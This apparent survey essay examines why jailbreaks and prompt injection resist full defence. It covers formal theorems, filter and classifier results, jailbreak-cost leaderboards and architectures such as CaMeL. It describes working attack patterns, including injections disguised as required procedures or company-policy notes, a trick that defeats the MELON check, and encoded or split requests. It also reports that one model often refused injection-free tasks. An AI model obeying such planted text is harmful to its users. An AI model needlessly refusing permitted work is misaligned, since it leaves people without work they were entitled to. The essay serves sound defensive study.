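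2. Let each sentence of the prompt fit the bad component better than the good one, by enough to raise the log-odds by 1.
3. After 14 sentences the log-odds are about 0.2, and the bad component has a weight of 55%.
4. After 18 sentences they are about 4.2, and its weight is over 98%.

The theorem gives a prompt length that is always enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

β is the average shift per sentence, and ε is the largest gap allowed between the model's behaviour and the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the example needs 18 sentences. The number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds seven sentences.

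Wolf and colleagues extended the proof to some common defences. If a standing instruction to behave well comes before the attacker's prompt, the prompt has to be longer, in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text it reads, and the attacker's text has to outweigh them. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra ln(n)/β sentences, which is about five for a hundred answers when β = 1.

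They also tried to measure these quantities. Nobody can extract the bad component of a real model, so they trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 to display an unwanted trait and used it as a substitute. For traits such as hostility to immigration, they estimated weights between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, but also shifts of 5 to 20 per sentence. For one trait, the estimates implied that a prompt of about three sentences would be enough to bring it out, and the ordinary chat model did show the trait at roughly that length. This result is decent support for the mechanism in a 2023 model without filters. It doesn't establish that help with weapons behaves the same way, because the theorem applies only if the bad component stays bad after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets.

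The proof also applies only to the model itself, with its weights fixed. It doesn't cover filters, and a strict limit on prompt length could in theory block the attack.

### Removing the knowledge from training

A developer can also try to reduce α to zero. A model can't give working instructions for something it neither knows nor can work out. It might still be willing to try, and the theorem would still apply to that willingness, but a wrong answer is much less dangerous.

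In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about such threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

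This way around Wolf and colleagues' theorem is probably less promising against hacking, which consists largely of ordinary programming skill that no developer wants to remove. It may work better against biological weapons, which depend more on particular facts.

Removal matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them on their own machines without any filter or account check. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

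### Whether a filter can judge meaning

To decide whether a text is harmful, a filter usually has to judge what it means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this reliably.

Glukhov and colleagues first considered filtering the programs that language models write. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable, so the general problem is undecidable, like Cohen's problem of detecting viruses. The researchers concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and real answers have limited length. A filter can also accept some errors, as virus scanners do, for instance by blocking any program it can't classify.

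Their other theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user requests, that the user may know how to decode the result, and that the filter sees only the answer. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. Any permitted answer might therefore be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter that has to catch encoded text must block either everything or nothing.

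The conclusion depends heavily on the filter checking the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for a system that also considers the user's request, as the newest filters do. It is also hard for an attacker to choose a code that makes an answer look innocent without knowing the answer in advance. An ordinary cipher produces gibberish, which a filter can block because it is unreadable, though this would annoy some honest users.

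Glukhov and colleagues' remaining argument has held up better. Someone can ask for the harmless parts of a harmful whole in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. In an Isaac Asimov novel, several robots each take an innocent-looking step towards poisoning a person in the same way. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can't prevent this, because no single conversation contains anything forbidden. Even a filter that permits only two different answers leaks one bit of information each time.

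The defender can look at the conversations together, contrary to the assumption that nobody does. Getting a page of 3,000 characters at one bit per conversation would take about 24,000 conversations, which a provider that monitors accounts would surely notice. The provider would have much more trouble noticing a few ordinary requests for pieces of software, especially from several accounts, so monitoring makes the attack harder without ruling it out. The attacker also has to know how the pieces fit together, and many people who would want the finished product don't know that.

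Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating the matter as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, and companies have since moved in that direction. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, suspends accounts, and limits its models' most sensitive abilities to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic stores the conversations of customers who use its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it has lost goodwill with customers over the policy.

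### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Every filter adds cost and delay, so developers prefer small ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for instance, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that such a gap can make a filter useless against some prompts.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes little time to create but a fixed, larger amount of time to open. Extra machines don't help because each step depends on the one before. Assuming that such puzzles exist, Ball and colleagues show that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a matching source of harmful prompts with a sealed request inside. The model has enough time to open the request, but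 a significantly faster filter does not, so it can't distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. The model in the proof has a special mode for opening puzzles and obeying their contents. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body such as a regulator needs a filter that works for every model, including models it has no reason to trust. This is a good argument about regulators, but it has less force for a company that filters a model it built itself.

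The theorem does not apply if a company runs a filter as powerful as the model, which might roughly double the cost of each answer. The company can also let the filter read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the model has already decoded a hidden request, the filter may be able to find the decoded request there without decoding it again. The theorem covers only filters that work from outside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's internals.

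Another of their theorems covers filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it assumes that harm is very hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that building an output filter is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Companies have concentrated their filters on areas such as chemical weapons, where experts can usually tell whether a text contains usable instructions, so the theorem probably matters less there than for subtle manipulation.

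They also prove a result about filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. This result requires a watermark that survives the rewriting, so this part of the case against filters depends on some success with another of the five problems.

In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 published jailbreak prompts to two older filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When they disguised the prompts in ways inspired by the theorem, the rates rose to as much as 88% and 92%, respectively. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters increasing amounts of computation and found that the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that some harmful answers will always get through, since the filters and the scoring relied largely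 on keywords, and better filters might well have done better.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how well strong filters work. Its Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025, are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that prototype refused harmless requests too often for ordinary use.

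A revised version was practical. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The filter stopped nearly everyone from doing what had previously taken minutes, but it did not meet a worst-case standard.

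Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic presented a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It judges each answer together with the preceding conversation, so the condition that Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about disguised text requires no longer holds. It also examines the model's activations, and it runs a more compute-intensive filter only when a lighter one flags something suspicious. The system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and adds roughly 1% to the computation required. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

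| System | Harmless traffic refused | Added computing cost | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 0.38% extra | 23.7% | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | about 0.05% | about 1% | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |

The hours are not directly comparable because the testers and the rules differed, but the compute figures are more informative. Within a year, protection came to need much less compute without an obvious loss of strength, although Ball and colleagues' first theorem might lead readers to expect a good filter to need about as much compute as the model. Reading activations probably helped, since it lets the filter reuse computation the model has already done.

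### Expert time and money per jailbreak

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had broken every system they had tested, according to Davies. But for some models, the time required had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because companies had concentrated their efforts on biology.

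More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the gains to deliberate engineering.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost in dollars. For the July 2026 leaderboard, the researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 assembled by an experienced tester. Combinations that passed two smaller screening rounds counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

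| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The true counts are probably somewhat higher, since the automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified and rarely marked a failed answer as successful. The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists among the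 combinations. A different method might find one for less.

None of the three formal arguments can explain why one model cost over two hundred times as much to break as another, since all four models learned from vast amounts of text and all four companies could use the same kinds of filter. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI, and note that those companies have publicly described methods that would stop the attacks. Progress elsewhere was uneven. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as before in the other four areas.

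The results are also somewhat more credible because they come from FAR.AI. Its head, Adam Gleave, helped to find the attacks on Go programs, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences against misuse were possible. FAR.AI is still cautious about the two models that held up, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

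### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

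Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that the jailbreak that prompted the order was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. Testers inside and outside the company, including AISI, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider" and expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It added that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company.

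The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. By then Anthropic had slightly strengthened its wording, saying it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

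That is an extrapolation from experience, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. It is still well supported as a description of the present, because narrow jailbreaks exist for every model that anyone has tested thoroughly. A rule that withdrew models over any jailbreak would be a worst-case standard that no current model could meet. Some jailbreaks may still justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

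### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the release, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks that the model carried out largely by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave its abilities intact. Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, judged them at least as severe as the jailbreak that had led to the suspension of Fable 5. Yet in the following week, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on the same model and found no universal jailbreak.

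Both results can be right because the attacks were made under very different conditions. AISI's testers could see the filter's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its verdict on each attempt, so they could work out why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and never revised them in response to the model's behaviour. They left out adaptive methods because of the expense, although such methods had broken a dozen published defences for language models in 2025.

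The tasks and timing also differed. FAR.AI scored answers in a chat, while AISI's jailbreaks also worked in long autonomous tasks, where a filter has to detect harm spread over many small steps. On OpenAI's own set of difficult examples, its monitoring system caught about 95% of the biological cases but only 81% of the cyber cases. FAR.AI also ran its test after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported.

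OpenAI's automated search was less productive than AISI's experts. The company used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards active, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and none after further changes to the safeguards. When OpenAI turned the blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so defenders can't count on a jailbreak to make the model less competent.

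Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, told Forlini and Kahn that patching the jailbreaks AISI found blocks those specific attacks but not the category they belong to. AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal ones. OpenAI's stated aim is to make them slow and costly to find. The "hours" AISI needed are a poor measure of whether OpenAI has succeeded, because AISI could watch the filter at work, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI's report gives no figure for how long the same experts would take with an ordinary account.

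## Prompt injection against AI agents

A prompt injection is planted text that hijacks an AI agent (a language model that can use tools, for instance to send e-mail or make payments) while it works for a user. The user is a victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the model can simply refuse. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that refusing is not enough against prompt injection. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it to finish the user's task.

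### Instructions and data in one stream

TechSpot credits the software developer Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He argues that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an e-mail all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and that nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. Developers can put markers around the e-mail and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the markers and the warning are tokens too, and an attacker can type a fake closing marker. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls this mixing the "original sin" of language models. He adds that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input and apply them safely to another part.

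In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues compromised real applications by placing instructions where a model would later retrieve them, which showed that an attacker doesn't have to write to the model directly.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. OpenAI wrote in the same month that the problem is unlikely ever to be completely solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, gave the same reason as Willison for doubting a full fix, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). All three based their case on the architecture of language models, and a record of failed defences supports it, but none of them offered a proof.

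SQL injection, which gave the problem its name, had a similar cause and has a good fix. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command such as "find the customer named ...". A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the name early, and the database then runs the rest as a command. The fix is to send the command and the name separately. The database reads the command with a blank in it, works out what the command will do, and only then fills in the blank, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. Programmers who do this consistently don't need to recognise malicious names.

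A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterized SQL query, which holds only data. Some users also don't want instructions and data strictly separated. Someone may ask an agent to carry out the requests in a colleague's e-mail, in which case the data legitimately contains instructions. A fix like SQL's would therefore require a different design around the model, and it would probably make some of these tasks harder or impossible.

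### The Defense Trilemma

Two proofs published in 2026 try to turn the informal argument into a theorem. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no wrapper can be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and also bring every prompt's score below τ. The theorem assumes that the score itself changes gradually, and that the space of prompts is all in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. The proof runs as follows:

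1. Take the set of prompts that the wrapper leaves unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, this set includes its own edge: if unchanged prompts come ever closer to some prompt z, the wrapper leaves z unchanged too.
2. The set contains every safe prompt, so it also contains the edge of the safe region.
3. The safe region has an edge that lies outside it. Otherwise the safe prompts would form a separate piece, and the space would not be in one piece.
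4. Let z be a prompt on that edge. Safe prompts come arbitrarily close to z, so its score cannot be above τ. But z is not safe, so its score cannot be below τ either. It is exactly τ.
5. The wrapper leaves z unchanged, so the model receives a prompt whose score is not below τ.

For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and τ is 0.5. A wrapper that leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged but sends 0.5 to 0 must jump at 0.5, so it isn't continuous. It is still a good defence, and Bhatt and colleagues themselves give it as an example of what becomes possible without continuity.

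Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in the proof assistant Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but it may have limited relevance to actual defences. The unchanged prompt z scores exactly τ, and a developer can set τ low enough that borderline prompts are harmless. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the theorem would then still hold, but leaving z unchanged would do no harm.

A stronger theorem in the same paper says that some clearly unsafe prompts also survive, if the danger score rises steeply enough beyond the edge. Within distance r of z, a wrapper can lower a prompt's score by at most

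ℓ × (K + 1) × r,

where K limits how far the wrapper can spread nearby prompts apart and ℓ is the steepest slope of the score along the wrapper's own moves. With ℓ = 1 and K = 1, the most it can take off at a distance of 0.1 is 0.2. If the score rises with a slope of 5, a prompt at that distance scores τ + 0.5 and still has at least τ + 0.3 after the rewrite. Bhatt and colleagues estimated roughly these values for Meta's Llama 3 8B, although ℓ and K came from a hypothetical wrapper. When the score is equally steep in every direction, the condition never holds and the theorem has no consequences.

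Text is also discrete. No prompt lies between two that differ by one character, so real prompts don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through any finite set of observations, and that the theorem holds for the surface. But a defender only has to handle prompts that somebody can type, not the points between them. For finite sets, Bhatt and colleagues prove the weaker result that a wrapper which makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Most defenders would accept that, because a program that replaces every attack with "the user sent something unsafe" is meant to discard information.

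An ordinary filter falls outside the theorem in the same way, because a decision to block or pass is a jump. Bhatt and colleagues list hard blocklists, filters on answers, better training, changes of architecture and human review among the defences it doesn't cover. In their own experiment, they sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into 82 cells of a grid, 66 of them unsafe, and simulated wrappers that move a prompt a limited number of steps across the grid. A limit of one step left 55 cells unsafe, five steps left 3, and eight steps left none. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the wrappers move prompts in jumps.

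The theorem's model also scores a prompt as a whole, ignoring who wrote each part, and that distinction is what makes prompt injection a separate problem. "Forward this file to Ruth" is harmless when the user writes it but an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page, and a score based only on the text can't distinguish the two cases. The theorem is about rewriting dangerous prompts in general and probably fits jailbreaks better.

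### The inseparability proof

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) address authorship directly in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They start from the fact that a standard model turns each token into the same list of numbers whether it comes from the developer or a stranger, and they combine three results.

The first concerns working out where a piece of text came from. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that a detector sees only the model's internal representation of the text. Even the best possible detector then errs at a rate of

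½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. With TV = 0.9 the detector is wrong 5% of the time. For single words an overlap is certain, since developers and strangers both write "the". For whole passages Pant and colleagues have to assume it. They measured the difference between the two kinds of text inside Llama 3.1 8B, using another statistic, and found that it rose from 0.61 at the bottom layer to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell back to 0.76 near the top. So the model does partly tell them apart, and then partly loses the distinction.

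Next, they show that untrusted text reaches the computations that determine what the model does. This is expected, because a model can't summarise an e-mail without processing its text.

Their remaining result is that training can't cover every case. An attacker can write one request in endless ways, with other words, another language, odd characters or a meaningless suffix, but any training set is finite. Good behaviour on the versions in training therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the others.

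Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. The three results support a narrower claim, that nobody can certify a model as safe just because it behaved well on finitely many examples. They don't show that every model must fail, since a model could in principle have learned the right rule and apply it to versions it never saw. The same is true of nearly everything people train models to do, including arithmetic.

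The security property in the proof is also a poor match for prompt injection. It requires a model's decisions to depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how the attacker encodes it. A model could therefore satisfy it by obeying every planted instruction in every encoding, or violate it by refusing to read unusual encodings, even if it ignored all planted instructions. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. The attacks changed only the length and wording of the answers, which the researchers concede is not a violation in the strict sense.

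The most useful part of the paper is probably its list of exceptions. The theorem doesn't apply if separate networks process instructions and data, if the architecture blocks untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, or if a program outside the model decides which tools it may use. Under the classification in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, the theorem is an indistinguishability result, which new information can overcome. That information is easy to supply here, because the software that assembles the prompt receives each part from a known source. Starting at the first layer, one existing design, ASIDE, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different representations, so an attacker can't forge the difference. The model still has to learn to act on that difference, because labeling the tokens doesn't by itself stop the model from following instructions in the data.

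### Twelve published defences

The failures of practical defences are better evidence for pessimism than either proof. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks. The original papers had reported that most of these defences let almost no attacks through. Some of the researchers had broken image defences in the same way years earlier.

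They used four kinds of attack. One follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but it was unreliable on text. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third has a language model mutate a pool of attacks and keeps the most effective ones. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the best automated result they describe for each defence. Except for Data Sentinel's, each figure is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker succeeded.

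| Approach | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tried |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

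Against a fixed list of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign 2%.

Many of the successful injections look mundane. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The attack that got past this defense presented the malicious steps as a procedure the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Another injection, which got past the Protect AI filter, was a note that company policy required deleting a certain file after every calendar change. Real companies have rules like that, so a filter can't easily block such notes without also blocking genuine ones.

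The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON treats this as evidence of an injected instruction in the material and raises an alarm. The automated search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. When the attacker did know, the search found a simple addition to the text, telling anyone summarising it to disregard the instructions, that raised the success rate to 95%.

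Human participants did even better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 working attacks on Spotlighting alone.

Nasr and colleagues designed their study to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They used a lot of computation and, when testing filters, gave the attacker the filter's confidence score. A criminal with only a few tries and no feedback would do worse. They argue that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing isn't secure in any serious sense. That standard is fair for a bank but perhaps too strict for a tool that summarises news. They also say that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. All twelve defences depend on a model or filter detecting an attack, or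 on the model resisting it, so their failure isn't evidence against designs that depend on neither.

### Training on larger sets of attacks

Developers also use automated tools to attack their own agents, collect the attacks that succeed, and train the agents to resist them. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues found that training on a larger collection can leave an agent less resistant to attack. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models on each collection and tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked those 40 because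 simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected model. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
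| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 8 |

Training on PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four rows. But two of those three differences amount to only one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The headline result depends mostly on the first row. The comparison is between two collections of attacks, so it isn't evidence that training on attacks is worse than no training.

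The explanation from He and colleagues is more convincing than the counts. An attack tool that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, gets rewarded for repeating it in new words, so training an agent on thousands of its attacks may fix only one weakness. To avoid this, He and colleagues built PIPETTE, a tool that sorts attacks by the trick they use and earns an extra reward for new tricks. Agents trained on its attacks resisted injections much better. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. This improves on the training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, although nobody has yet tested it against several hundred human attackers.

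### Success rates and the number of attempts

Current models fall for standard injections much less often than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured this in October 2026 on an extended version of AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and chat messages. In the extended version, several agents share the work. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks, with no defence beyond its own training.

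| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacked tasks in which the injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

A low rate of successful injections can have several causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is probably too weak to carry out many of the attackers' tasks, since it also fails at most of the users' tasks. Claude Fable 5 often refused tasks that contained no injection, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's rate of zero that it is immune. The attacks in the test are fixed, and in large competitions, adaptive attackers have found successful injections against every leading model they tried.

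The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Even zero successes in 949 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, at which 250 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. But planting text in thousands of web pages costs very little, and Willison's remark that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", made about filters that catch 99% of injections, applies here too.

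### CaMeL

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Several of them, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also helped to break the twelve defences. CaMeL assumes that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it, and limits what that model can do rather than trying to make it resist them.

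CaMeL builds on a design that Willison had proposed in 2023, with two language models. The privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison follows one task through the system, in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request, and nothing else, and writes a short program. The program fetches the last e-mail, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
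2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns an address. The program accepts only something that has the form of an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the e-mail.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

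Suppose the e-mail contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The order may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does. A cleverer attacker would get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design didn't prevent this, but CaMeL uses the tag and the policy to catch it.

This defense works like the one against SQL injection. The system sets the sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text, which can then only supply values for those actions. The language models inside CaMeL still read everything as one stream of tokens, so the architectural argument is right about models but does not extend to the systems people can build from them. CaMeL also falls under Pant and colleagues' exceptions, because a program outside the model ultimately controls the tools.

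Test results support CaMeL's guarantee. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks comparable to that of an undefended agent. But in the rerun reported in *SecureClaw*, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adapter used to connect CaMeL to the test may have caused it to fail some tasks, and researchers have no reason to carefully tune a system that competes with their own.

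Peters-Gill and colleagues' figures are more informative because they compare the same models with and without CaMeL. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write a complete program without seeing the data the program will handle, and models that are better at programming do this better. The loss in completed tasks may therefore continue to shrink as models improve.

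However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. In that form it still prevents planted text from adding new actions, but it would send Bob's reminder to the attacker. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on the policy checks, which the full guarantee requires, halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. This overhead is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive for users who give an agent access to a bank account.

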